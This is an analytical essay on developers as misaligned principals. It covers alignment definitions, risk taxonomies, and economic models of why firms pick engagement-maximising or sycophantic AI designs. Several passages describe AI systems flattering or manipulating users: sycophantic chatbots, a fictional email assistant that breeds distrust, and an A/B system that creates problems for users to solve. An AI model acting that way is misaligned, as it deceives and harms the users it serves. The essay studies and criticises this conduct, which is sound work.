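# The developer as a misaligned principal: how commercial incentives lead firms to choose harmful AI objectives

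## Whose goals an AI system serves, and how to classify harm its developer accepted

An AI system can do exactly what its developer wants and still harm its users or people who have never used it. This happens when the developer gains something from the system's behaviour, such as advertising revenue, returning users or an earlier release, while other people are harmed. Such a developer is a misaligned principal, meaning that the system acts on the developer's behalf but the developer's goals conflict with the interests of the people the system affects. AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If "people" means the developer, this doesn't fix the problem, because the system already pursues the developer's goals.

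In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) classify the same harm differently depending on whether the developer accepts it. In both of their examples, a man called Mark develops a recommendation model, which picks the posts each person sees, to maximise user engagement on a social network. The model does this but also increases political polarisation. Korinek and Balwit treat this as a failure of direct alignment if Mark is dismayed to find out, and as a failure of social alignment if he finds out and does not change course.

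### Principals, agents and two kinds of alignment

Economists call a party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. For example, an entrepreneur is the principal and her employee the agent, as are a firm and the recommendation model it uses. In the textbook problem, the agent has its own goals and the principal cannot see everything it does, so economists ask which rewards and penalties would make the agent act as the principal wants. With AI, as Korinek and Balwit point out, the principal builds the agent and has to give it goals. They divide that job into three steps: the principal works out what it wants, conveys this to the system, and gets the system to turn the goal into suitable actions.

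The dismayed Mark cared about more than engagement, but the goal he gave the model covered only engagement. Harm of this kind results from a specification error, in which the objective given to the system fails to express what the developer wanted. For the Mark who carried on, no step failed, because he knew what he wanted, gave the model that goal, and got the result he intended.

Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on others. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with society's, including the welfare of everyone it affects. Direct alignment accounts for other people only as far as the operator cares about them, so the same feed can meet one standard and fail the other.

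They use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and they note that these could be separate parties. For example, a start-up may build a companion app on a language model that a larger company trained. For this problem, the relevant developer is the firm that sets the training objective, the metrics and the release date.

A third term, intent alignment, comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Under his 2018 definition, which Korinek and Balwit quote, an AI system, A, is aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano deliberately kept the definition narrow. It concerns the system's aims rather than its results, so an assistant that misreads an instruction while trying to follow it still counts as aligned. A recommendation model can only loosely be said to try to do anything, but in that loose sense it is intent-aligned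 with the Mark who carries on. Korinek and Balwit make the general point that H may want something that does great harm to others.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the name "intent alignment" and described a system that tries to do what "we" want. When the definition uses H, a reader can put a social media company in H's place and see the difficulty at once, but "we" treats the developer and the people who live with its product as one party, which makes Mark's case hard to state. Korinek and Balwit find the same loose "we" in well-known definitions by Stuart Russell and Brian Christian.

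Externalities separate direct from social alignment. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not agree to it and are neither compensated nor charged for it. Polarisation is an externality because it affects voters who never opened Mark's app. Korinek and Balwit's other examples include surveillance, unfair discrimination against loan applicants, and systems that manipulate consumers into buying things on false pretexts. Economists use the term internality for a cost that users impose on their later selves because they do not foresee it or cannot resist. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it the next day has suffered an internality. The distinction is unclear when a product manipulates its users, because it is doubtful how far they agreed to anything.

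A developer can impose external costs without being a misaligned principal. Korinek and Balwit say that a system which creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having, and that a firm which takes customers from a rival by making a better product does nothing that society objects to. They call a system socially misaligned if society generally agrees that it would make different choices from the system's. They settle for general agreement because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved, no method short of dictatorship reliably turns many people's preferences into one consistent ranking of all the options. This makes their own example of polarisation a little less clear than it looks. Most people would agree that stark increases in polarisation are bad, but they would agree much less on how much engagement, or freedom to choose their own reading, to give up to avoid them.

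A few technical terms describe how a developer's objective reaches the system. The objective is what the developer wants, such as advertising revenue, and the metric is what it measures when it trains versions of the system or chooses between them. Retention, a common metric, is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the metric between the groups. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

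### Accident, misuse and structure

The best-known way of sorting AI risks divides them into accidents and misuse, and the Mark who carries on is hard to place in either group. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) set out a research programme on accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour from badly designed machine-learning systems. The dismayed Mark's feed fits this definition well, and classifying it as an accident helps him see that he needs to state the goal better and run tests that catch side effects. The same advice does nothing for the public if Mark does not mind the side effects, because he could specify his goal perfectly and get the same feed.

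Whether Mark's case counts as an accident depends on what "unintended" means. He did not aim at polarisation, but he knew about it and kept the model running. The AI researcher David Krueger raised this ambiguity in the discussion of a post on existential risk from AI, Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He asked whether people who say "intend" mean that developers sought an outcome, or merely that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. He wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident" and argued that calling such harm accidental absolves people who should have known better.

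Several readers disagreed. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island had the word in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. They seem to be right that, in ordinary usage, someone can be to blame for an accident. But their objection concerns only blame. With just two categories, a firm taken by surprise is still classed under accidents along with a firm that read the warning and went ahead. Seb Farquhar took Krueger to be describing a third category between the two, for harm that is negligent but that nobody intended. Krueger granted that the simple division had probably served *Concrete Problems* well, since the point there was that misuse is not the only thing to worry about.

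Misuse does not fit Mark's case any better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as the unethical use of AI and say that the clearest cases involve malice, such as faking videos for political disruption or turning drones into bombs. One could stretch "unethical" to cover a feed that its owner knows is divisive, but usual remedies such as keeping dangerous tools away from bad actors do not help when the actor built the tool, owns it, and runs it as a lawful business.

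Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves object that both categories cover only the final step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. They add a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape what people do with the technology. They want analysts to ask, among other things, whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, which fairly describes Mark's position.

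Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision system, which would have made the crash a textbook accident. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that the crash happened because people gave up a safety margin for career and market reasons, not because the car's perception failed.

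This is much closer to what happens in commercial AI development than either of the older categories. It explains why Mark is tempted, and why his successor might do the same if the board sacked him, but it explains less about Mark himself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that in many situations the level of risk would hardly change if one person or firm behaved differently. That is plausible for a small company in a crowted market, but less so for the owner of a dominant social network, where one decision about the ranking model changes what every user sees. An account built around incentives also leaves out whether anybody knew about the harm. Shah made a similar point in his exchange with Krueger, that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed, but worried that people who blame developers will make the opposite error of concluding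 that developers only need to take more care, and will leave the incentives alone.

### What the creators expected

In *TASRA* (2023), Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify harm by accountability: whose actions led to it, whether those people acted as a unit, and whether they acted deliberately. These questions form a decision tree for harm on the scale of a whole society, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. The table applies the tree to the two Marks, assuming that the social network is large and that Mark knows it is.

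| Question about the technology's creators | Category if the answer is no | Dismayed Mark | Mark who carries on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a unified group that is primarily accountable? | Diffusion of responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| Do they expect a major impact on society? | "Bigger than expected" | Yes | Yes |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | "Worse than expected" | No | Yes |
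| Do they intend the harm? | Willful indifference | Does not arise | No |
| Are they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation (if yes, state weaponisation) | Does not arise | Does not arise |

The Mark who carries on falls under willful indifference, Critch and Russell's term for creators who knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of a primary goal such as profit or influence. Of the classifications in use, theirs comes closest to giving him his own category. Under their classification, he differs from the dismayed Mark on one question, whether he expected the risk.

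That answer can change over time, but the tree doesn't record dates. As far as Korinek and Balwit tell us, the Mark who later carried on was as ignorant as the other on launch day. Anyone who used the tree to classify his case that morning would have stopped at "worse than expected". His case became one of willful indifference later, when he found out and left the model running.

The other difficulty is that "the creators" rarely all agree. Two of Critch and Russell's fictional stories show how much this matters. In the first, a technology company releases an assistant that drafts email replies and privately explains to the user why each reply is a good idea. The assistant improves through positive feedback, which it gets whenever the user sends the suggested message. Users send more of these messages when the explanation has made them nervous about the other person. Over some years, a large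 part of the population grows anxious and distrustful in writing. The company did not know this was happening, and its staff wish they had thought to ask users how they were feeling about their email. Critch and Russell classify this harm as "worse than expected".

In the second story, a firm called X-corp runs an automated A/B testing system that tries new settings to expand its user base. The system learns to make users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the process benefits users, but changing a profitable strategy never seems convenient. One employee gets an outside non-profit to do an audit. The testing system is too opaque to analyse, and no rule requires X-corp to make it intelligible. The auditors find no fault, and the company keeps growing.

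Critch and Russell use X-corp to illustrate willful indifference, but nobody in the story ever has proof of harm, and an investigation has in a sense cleared the firm. X-corp has a warning from its own staff and an ongoing reason not to follow it up. If this is willful indifference, the category must include people who could have known about the harm but preferred not to, as well as people who knew. That reading seems right, because requiring proof would reward firms for keeping their systems hard to inspect.

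### Who gains and who pays

Critch and Russell also remark that a plan to make an AI system benefit society has to reckon with at least four players: the system, its creators, its users, and everybody else. The same four parties are the starting point for a different sort of classification, which sets aside what the developer knew and looks at who comes out ahead. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study written mostly by staff of Google DeepMind and Google Research, call an AI system misaligned if it disproportionately favours:

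- the AI agent at the expense of the user, for example by manipulating the user to serve the agent's goals;
- the AI agent at the expense of society, for example where that manipulation spreads misinformation;
- the user at the expense of society, for example by letting the user dominate others;
- the developer at the expense of the user, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals;
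- the developer at the expense of society, for example by creating undue risk or undermining valuable institutions;
- society at the expense of the user, for example by limiting the user's freedom too far for the sake of national security.

Two of the six failure modes put the developer first. Gabriel and colleagues trace them to corporations' commercial objectives, which they say exert an independent force on the direction of a technology and can lead to systems designed to keep users engaged or dependent, or to extract information from them. Mark's feed belongs under "the developer at the expense of society" because of the polarisation it causes. If his users also lose sleep and would rather have been doing something else, it belongs under "the developer at the expense of the user" as well. This second heading gives harm to customers its own category, which the division into accident, misuse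 and structure does not. Korinek and Balwit's scheme also lacks one, since it counts users as part of the society that the system affects.

Under this classification, though, the two Marks are in the same position. The dismayed Mark's company still gained engagement, and society was harmed. Gabriel and colleagues have two further categories for harm to users or society that benefits nobody, such as harm from a system that breaks, but his case fits neither because the feed was profitable. They also observe that some unfair systems benefit no one, while others are unfair because it was profitable to move quickly and skip the analysis. Any supposed accident is worth checking for a gain of that sort.

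Almost every item in Gabriel and colleagues' list depends on what counts as "disproportionately", because every commercial product favours its developer to some extent. They offer no ratio for deciding this, but say the judgement should rest on principles that come out of a fair process of public deliberation, and on people's rights, which they do not think should simply be weighed against other people's gains. They also mention the opposite case, in which strong privacy protections please users but cut the developer off from valuable data. They say such a system could be value-aligned without being commercially viable.

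### Unforeseen, tolerated or wanted

Gabriel and colleagues' list classifies cases by who was harmed, and the decision tree classifies them by what the creators expected. A reader judging a particular firm's product needs a simpler test, which is whether, at the time of a given decision, the firm did not foresee the harm, foresaw and tolerated it, or wanted it.

Evidence that a firm knew about a harm can come from its internal research, the warnings it received, and what it did after it found out. This evidence needs to concern people who could have changed the objective, the metric or the release date. A memo to the head of product shows that the firm knew, but a junior analyst's private suspicion does not.

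Harm is unforeseen when nobody with that authority had good reason to expect it. The best evidence is sensibly designed research from before the launch that tested for the harm and did not find it, followed by a quick response once the harm came to light, such as withdrawing the version, changing the metric, or starting to measure what the firm had missed, as the makers of the fictional email assistant wished they had done. An absence of research is much weaker evidence, because a firm that took care not to look would have as little on file as one that was honestly surprised. Korinek and Balwit note that an operator may not have sufficient incentive to find out about harm, and that a lack of transparency makes harm easier to cover up. It helps to check what the firm did measure. A company that constantly runs A/B tests on retention had the means to find out whether its users are glad they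 stayed, even if it never asked them.

Harm is foreseen and tolerated when someone with authority received a finding or a specific warning about it, and the firm then launched, kept or extended the system without seriously attempting a remedy. The strongest evidence would be a document showing that the firm rejected an available fix after someone estimated how much it would reduce engagement or how many weeks of delay it would cause. The Uber engineers come close to this by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, since they could hardly have been unaware that the brake was off. Most cases will be less clear. An internal survey may show only that heavy users are unhappier, and a manager may doubt in good faith that the product is the cause. Whether the firm then orders a better study or drops the question helps to classify the case.

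A developer wants a harm only if the harm helps achieve the developer's goal. One way to check is to imagine the harm gone and everything else unchanged. Mark would lose nothing if his users became less polarised but clicked just as much, so he tolerates polarisation and does not want it. X-corp would stop growing if its users stopped making trouble for each other, because that trouble sends them to its tools. Critch and Russell call this pattern racketeering, which means creating new problems for users that make them rely more on the system.

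Even so, X-corp's managers did not exactly want the harm. An automated testing process selected for it, and nobody at the company understood the mechanism. Because profiting from a harm does not prove that a firm wanted it, one would need evidence that people understood how the harm produced the revenue and chose the design for that reason, or that they rejected an alternative that earned as much without it. Outside of crime and war, such evidence is likely to be rare, and the documents will usually support at most the conclusion that the firm tolerated the harm.

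Rob Bensinger, who also took part in the discussion of Krueger's post, raised an objection that applies to any test of this kind. If the fault lies in the developer's state of mind, he wrote, developers will examine their own thoughts, notice nothing that feels negligent, and conclude that the risk is low. This is a good reason to rely on records and dates and to give almost no weight to how anyone felt, including Mark's dismay.

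Classifying a harm as "tolerated" does not mean the developer was wrong to accept it. Doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects, and Korinek and Balwit's job-displacing system may be worth running even when its harms are fully known. The test establishes what the developer knew when it decided. Whether the decision was acceptable depends on how large the harm was, who bore it and what they got in return, which Gabriel and colleagues discuss under the heading of proportion.

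Cases tend to move from the unforeseen class into the tolerated one. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this pattern indifference and distinguish it from both accident and misuse. Tobacco companies set out to make an enjoyable product, learned from their own research that it caused cancer, and kept marketing it for decades. Ford set out to make an affordable car, discovered that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision, and, according to the 1977 account that Grey and Segerie cite, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall. The makers of OxyContin set out to treat pain, learned about addiction from clinical trials, and kept marketing the drug. These brief summaries of other people's reporting do not settle what any of the firms knew on a particular day, but they show how a harmful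 product can begin without bad intentions and continue with the firm's knowledge.

Two things push a case in this direction. The first is that running an AI service requires repeated decisions. The developer retrains the model, ships new versions and renews its choice of metric, each time with whatever it has learned since the last. Ignorance can excuse the first version, but not one released after the study came back. The second is money. Critch and Russell observe that by the time anyone notices the harm, the company may already be profiting greatly from its strategy, which makes reform difficult unless there is some chance of exposure or outside intervention.

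Korinek and Balwit do not say what the dismayed Mark does after his discovery. If he changes the model's goal, his case remains a specification error that he corrected. He may reasonably need some weeks to find the cause and build a fix. If he is still running the same model a year later, he has become the other Mark. The feed originally failed to do what he wanted, but he has now shown that he is willing to accept what it does. His later knowledge does not mean that he tolerated the harm done before he discovered it. Anyone classifying Facebook's ranking change or the ChatGPT update of April 2025 therefore has to ask what the firm knew at launch and at each later date on which it could have acted.

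A firm can also delay the move by never commissioning the study. If only completed research counted as knowledge, the test would penalize companies for investigating their own products. So a specific, credible warning that the firm chose not to investigate has to count as foresight. By that rule, X-corp tolerated the harm from the time its employees complained.

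## Why a profit-seeking firm can rationally choose a harmful objective

In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark left his recommendation model running after he learned it was polarising people. They do not give his reasons, but the simplest explanation is that changing the model would have reduced his revenue, while the polarisation cost him nothing. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding how flattering a chatbot should be, and a small formal model makes it precise.

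### A model with one decision

The numbers in this model are illustrative. A firm chooses e, the engagement intensity of its product. Raising e could mean sending more notifications, tuning a chatbot to agree more often, or removing the natural stopping points from a feed. Each user pays whatever the product seems worth to them, and the firm earns 12e − e² per user after costs. The product also harms the user by e²/2, which the user does not foresee, and harms other people by another e²/2. Total welfare is the profit minus both harms.

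| e | Profit | Harm to the user | Harm to others | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 27 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 35 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The firm raises e until doing so no longer adds to profit. A small increase in e adds profit at a rate of 12 − 2e, which falls to zero at e = 6. Profit there is 36, but the two harms also total 36, so total welfare is 0. The best e for everyone combined maximizes profit minus the harms, which is 12e − 2e². This grows at a rate of 12 − 4e and peaks at e = 3, where total welfare is 18.

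If the firm moved from 6 to 3, it would lose 9 and other people would lose 27 less. Nobody offers the firm a share of that 27, so it stays at 6. The step from 5 to 6 is even more lopsided, since the firm gains 1 and other people lose 11.

The gap arises because each extra unit of e causes harm that the firm does not pay for. Half of this harm is an internality and half is an externality. The calculation does not depend on what the firm knows. If an audit proved to the firm's managers that the harm existed, the harm would change from unforeseen to tolerated, but the most profitable e would still be 6.

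If users foresee the harm to themselves, each pays e²/2 less, and profit becomes 12e − 1.5e². Profit peaks at e = 4, where the firm earns 24 and total welfare is 16. Welfare is below its maximum of 18 because the firm still ignores the harm to others.

A charge of 6 per unit of e would lead the firm to choose e = 3 even if users foresaw none of the harm. Profit after the charge is 12e − e² − 6e, or 6e − e², which peaks at e = 3. The charge is 6 because harm grows at that rate at e = 3. The firm keeps 9, the government collects 18, and harm is 9, so welfare is 18. Whoever sets the charge needs to know how much harm users already foresee. If they foresee all the harm to themselves, a charge of 3 is enough, and a charge of 6 would push e down to 2, where welfare is 16, the same as with no charge. Legal liability and regulation can also change the firm's choice by making harm expensive.

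### Foreseeing a harm and resisting it

The model assumes that users who foresee a harm will pay less for the product. This is doubtful for people who plan to look at their phone for five minutes and put it down an hour later. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having a planning self, whose preferences count as the person's real ones, and an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is on the screen.

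The user consumes items such as posts or videos one after another. Four quantities matter:

- v is the average value of an item to the planning self while it still wants more;
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead;
- q is the probability, after each item, that the planning self wants to continue;
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

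A visit has two phases. In the first, the planning self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gives a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the planning self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each wastes W. Adding the phases together gives:

- expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)
- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

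Moreishness lowers the user's utility and lengthens the session. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user consumes 2 items on average and gets a utility of 4. At p = 0.5, the average session lasts 3 items and utility is 3. At p = 0.8, it lasts 6 items and utility is 0. Above p = 0.8, the planning self would rather stay away, so use drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero utility. They find the same when more moreish items are also more valuable, although a moderate amount of moreishness can then make the user better off.

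The platform in their paper is trying to make its users happy, but it can observe how long people stay and not whether they are glad they did. Sessions can lengthen because the product is better or because it is more moreish, so a firm can end up with the harmful design despite good intentions. A firm that earns money from session length has much less reason to find out which of the two it has built.

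Their planning self also correctly foresees how much time the impulsive self will waste, and it opens the app anyway as long as the visit is worthwhile overall. Foresight therefore limits the harm only at the point where the user would quit, so the step from e = 6 to e = 4 in the numerical model looks optimistic for a free product. A subscription business may have to cut its price as the harm grows, but an advertising business loses nothing until people use the product less.

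Engagement and utility can diverge for reasons other than impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content doesn't tempt users to keep going any more than the best content does, it must hold their interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. A chatbot that spread its answer over five exchanges would be much the same.

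### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how self-control problems affect social media use. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

They randomised two treatments separately. One paid people $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The other treatment let people set daily time limits for their own apps, which in most cases they could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to do this, but 78% set limits that constrained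 their use and kept those limits until the end of the experiment. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22-minute effect of the limits because, in the model, using an app less today weakens the habit that drives tomorrow's use. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds. The 22 minutes is closer to a direct observation, but the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. The participants were also volunteers in the early months of the pandemic. When the researchers reweighted the sample to look more like the country as a whole, the modelled effect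 went up.

The control group underestimated its future use by only about 4%, and people were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits. Much of the internality from social media therefore seems to come from harm that people foresee but fail to resist. The size of the problem varies widely. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. This suggests that a company which maximises time spent will gain a good deal of time that people would rather have spent differently. It doesn't show that any platform set out to exploit a lack of self-control, since the experiment studied users and not companies' decisions.

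The harm from a sycophantic chatbot may be harder to foresee. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how one can mislead even a user who reasons well and is not prone to wishful thinking. The user tells the chatbot what they believe and asks for evidence. The chatbot replies with examples chosen to fit the belief, whether or not it is true. The user does not know the examples were chosen this way, so they treat them as independent evidence and become more confident.

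*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users thought the company had chosen sycophancy to increase engagement and retention, while others thought it was a side effect of training. These opinions are weak evidence about the company's reasons. The paper also reports that some users who felt manipulated stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks, which is a cost to the company. In the numerical model, if half the users foresee the harm to themselves and the firm must set the same e for everyone, the most profitable e is 4.8.

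### The customers who might leave

A firm can choose the wrong design even when its users foresee everything and act on it. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) analyses a monopolist that sets both the price and the quality of its product. The price it can charge depends on the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. The other customers would have bought anyway, so the price doesn't reflect how much they value quality.

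Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot company $2 a month per subscriber. The average subscriber would pay $5 more for it, but subscribers close to cancelling would pay only $1 more. If the company charges everyone the same price, it can add only about $1 before it starts to lose subscribers. So it leaves the safeguard out, even though its subscribers together value it at much more than it costs. If the subscribers close to cancelling care most about quality, the company can instead provide too much of it. Spence points out that a regulator who wants to correct the firm's choice needs to know how much the average customer values quality, which is hard to find out.

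Spence's argument is about prices, but something similar should happen when a firm runs A/B tests on retention. People who will come back tomorrow regardless and people who have already decided to leave don't affect the result, so it depends on those who are undecided. If flattery brings them back, the flattering version wins the test, even if the most committed users find it irritating or are worse off with it.

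### Harm that nobody in the firm wants

The numerical model treats the firm as one person who picks e. In a real company, the choice emerges from the work of many employees, whose pay and promotion depend on what their managers can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how this can produce a bad result even when the owners do not want it.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on measured results. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, a bigger bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. When the employer cannot measure some of the tasks, a bonus for the measurable ones may do more harm than good, and the best contract can be a fixed wage with no bonus. Their main example is paying teachers according to their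 pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers on piece rates might similarly produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out shared machines.

A product team with a retention target is in the teacher's position. The company can measure how many users return tomorrow, but it has no comparable measure of whether they will be glad next year that they came back. Even if every engineer works honestly toward the target, the team's attention will drift away from anything the target leaves out. Training a model on the same metric makes the problem worse, because the training process rewards only what is measured and lacks the restraint that an engineer's conscience or professional reputation may provide.

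Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the employer can weaken the bonus, restrict what workers do instead of paying them for results, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. In an AI company, this could mean a separate team that looks after users' welfare and has no retention target. But the employer in their model wants to protect the unmeasured work because it benefits from it, and a firm that earns more at e = 6 than at e = 3 has no such motive. Their theory explains how a company that wants to help its users can end up harming them, but its remedies offer less hope when the owners are content with that result.

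### Whether competition corrects the choice

In the numerical model, competition for users does not bring e down to 3, whether or not they foresee the harm to themselves. Users who foresee no harm prefer a product at e = 6 to one at e = 3, so a rival offering e = 3 would have to charge 9 less to attract them. Competition for these users would leave them with more of the 36 and the firms with less, but e would remain at 6. If users foresee the harm to themselves, firms will compete at e = 4, the level a single firm would also have chosen. Rivals will not lower e to 3, because the people who suffer the remaining harm are not choosing a product.

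*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) contains a more encouraging result. A user, Alice, chooses among several AI models whose goals may differ from hers. Each model commits to a rule for how it will converse, and Alice picks the rule that gives her the highest expected utility. In equilibrium, she does approximately as well as she would with a single perfectly aligned model, even if none of the models shares her goals exactly. But Alice has to know in advance what each rule would do for her on average, and the sycophantic chatbot's user doesn't know this. The guarantee also covers only Alice, so a conversation that benefits her could satisfy it even if it harmed other people.

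Other models are less favourable to competition. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), platforms compete for a user's attention with reports that can distort the user's choice. Access to more platforms gives the user more to choose from, but the paper subtracts the loss caused by distorted reports from this gain. If nothing assesses the credibility of the reports, it is a weak Nash equilibrium for every platform to always choose the maximum intensity. This means that no platform can do better by changing its behaviour alone, although it might do equally well. The result does not establish that platforms which learn by trial and error would reach this equilibrium.

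*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers a rival that switches to very addictive content. People stay longer on each visit but start fewer visits, so the rival attracts users less effectively. The paper shows that this could still push a competitor such as Instagram to show fewer advertisements, and even to give up so much profit that people use Instagram more than before. Users might welcome fewer advertisements, but it is unclear whether the extra use is good for them, which is the same question Kleinberg and colleagues raise.

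Competition can lower overall welfare even when each competing model predicts more accurately, according to earlier work reviewed in *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026). The paper also cites work on generative AI in which models tend to produce similar content and stronger competition reduces this tendency. Firms may compete on launch dates as well as design, and Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues warn in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that this can put cost and speed ahead of making the safest product.

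### Reasons to expect profit to serve users

People often return to a product because it is useful. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users close to the best possible result if all the content has roughly equal value and none of it is very moreish. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and moreish content to potato chips. A search tool or a coding assistant may well be closer to the first kind.

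A firm can check which kind of product it has by asking people how they feel after a session and comparing the answers with how long they stayed. It can't learn this from return visits alone. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, average utility keeps rising with session length if the planning self's interest tends to outlast the impulsive self's (q is greater than p) and an item is worth more than twice the alternative use of the time. If both conditions are reversed, utility keeps falling. If only one is reversed, utility can rise and then fall, which would suggest that the content is valuable but also hard to stop using.

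The benefits that users keep may also be much larger than the harms. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20.3 billion a year. They compare this with other estimates that a single platform gives users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is the value people get beyond what they pay. This is good evidence against the idea that people would be better off without social media, but little evidence about whether the platforms have chosen the right design. If each user in the numerical model also gained 50 from the product at any level of e, total welfare would be 50 at e = 6 and 68 at e = 3. The product would be well worth having even at e = 6, but the firm would still be wasting 18 per user by choosing that level.

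A firm's decision to make a chatbot more agreeable does not by itself prove that it chose a harmful objective, because the supposed harm may not occur. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's behaviour less polarised on average. That average covers many people and tasks, and the paper leaves open whether market forces will make sycophancy more common or more consequential.

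Reputation is another restraint, since a firm that expects to be in business for decades has a lot to lose. Suppose the firm in the numerical model can earn 36 a year at e = 6 until users discover the harm and all leave for good, or 24 a year indefinitely at e = 4. If the firm values next year's profit at 90% of this year's, restraint is more profitable as long as users would discover the harm within ten years. A start-up that urgently needs to show growth to investors might value next year's profit at only 50% of this year's, in which case restraint is more profitable only if users would discover the harm within one year.

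This depends on users punishing the firm. If they only start paying less once they understand the harm, the firm can move to e = 4 at that point and earn 24 a year from then on. Restraint from the start would also have earned it 24 a year, so it gains by earning 36 until users understand. Reputation also does little to protect outsiders unless customers care about them. A user who likes a feed has no self-interested reason to leave because it polarises other people.

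Finally, some AI products create benefits that the firm cannot charge for. A chatbot that helps a volunteer repair free software benefits everyone who uses that software. If each unit of e in the numerical model also brought other people a benefit of 12, total welfare would peak at e = 6, the level the firm chooses. With a larger benefit, the firm would set e too low. It seems doubtful, though, that these benefits grow with engagement intensity. The volunteer needs a correct answer, and more flattery or notifications would not improve the repair.

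### When profit and welfare agree

In a model like this one, the firm chooses the best e when the unpaid harm from a little more e equals the uncollected benefit. This can happen by luck, if a harm and a benefit happen to cancel. It happens more reliably if both are close to zero, which requires several things at once:

- users foresee the harm to themselves, and the firm loses revenue in proportion to it;
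- the customers who might leave value the product's design much as the average customer does;
- the product does no harm to outsiders, or the firm pays for it;
- other people gain little from a higher e that the firm cannot charge for;
- the metrics that the firm's staff and models work towards reflect all of this.

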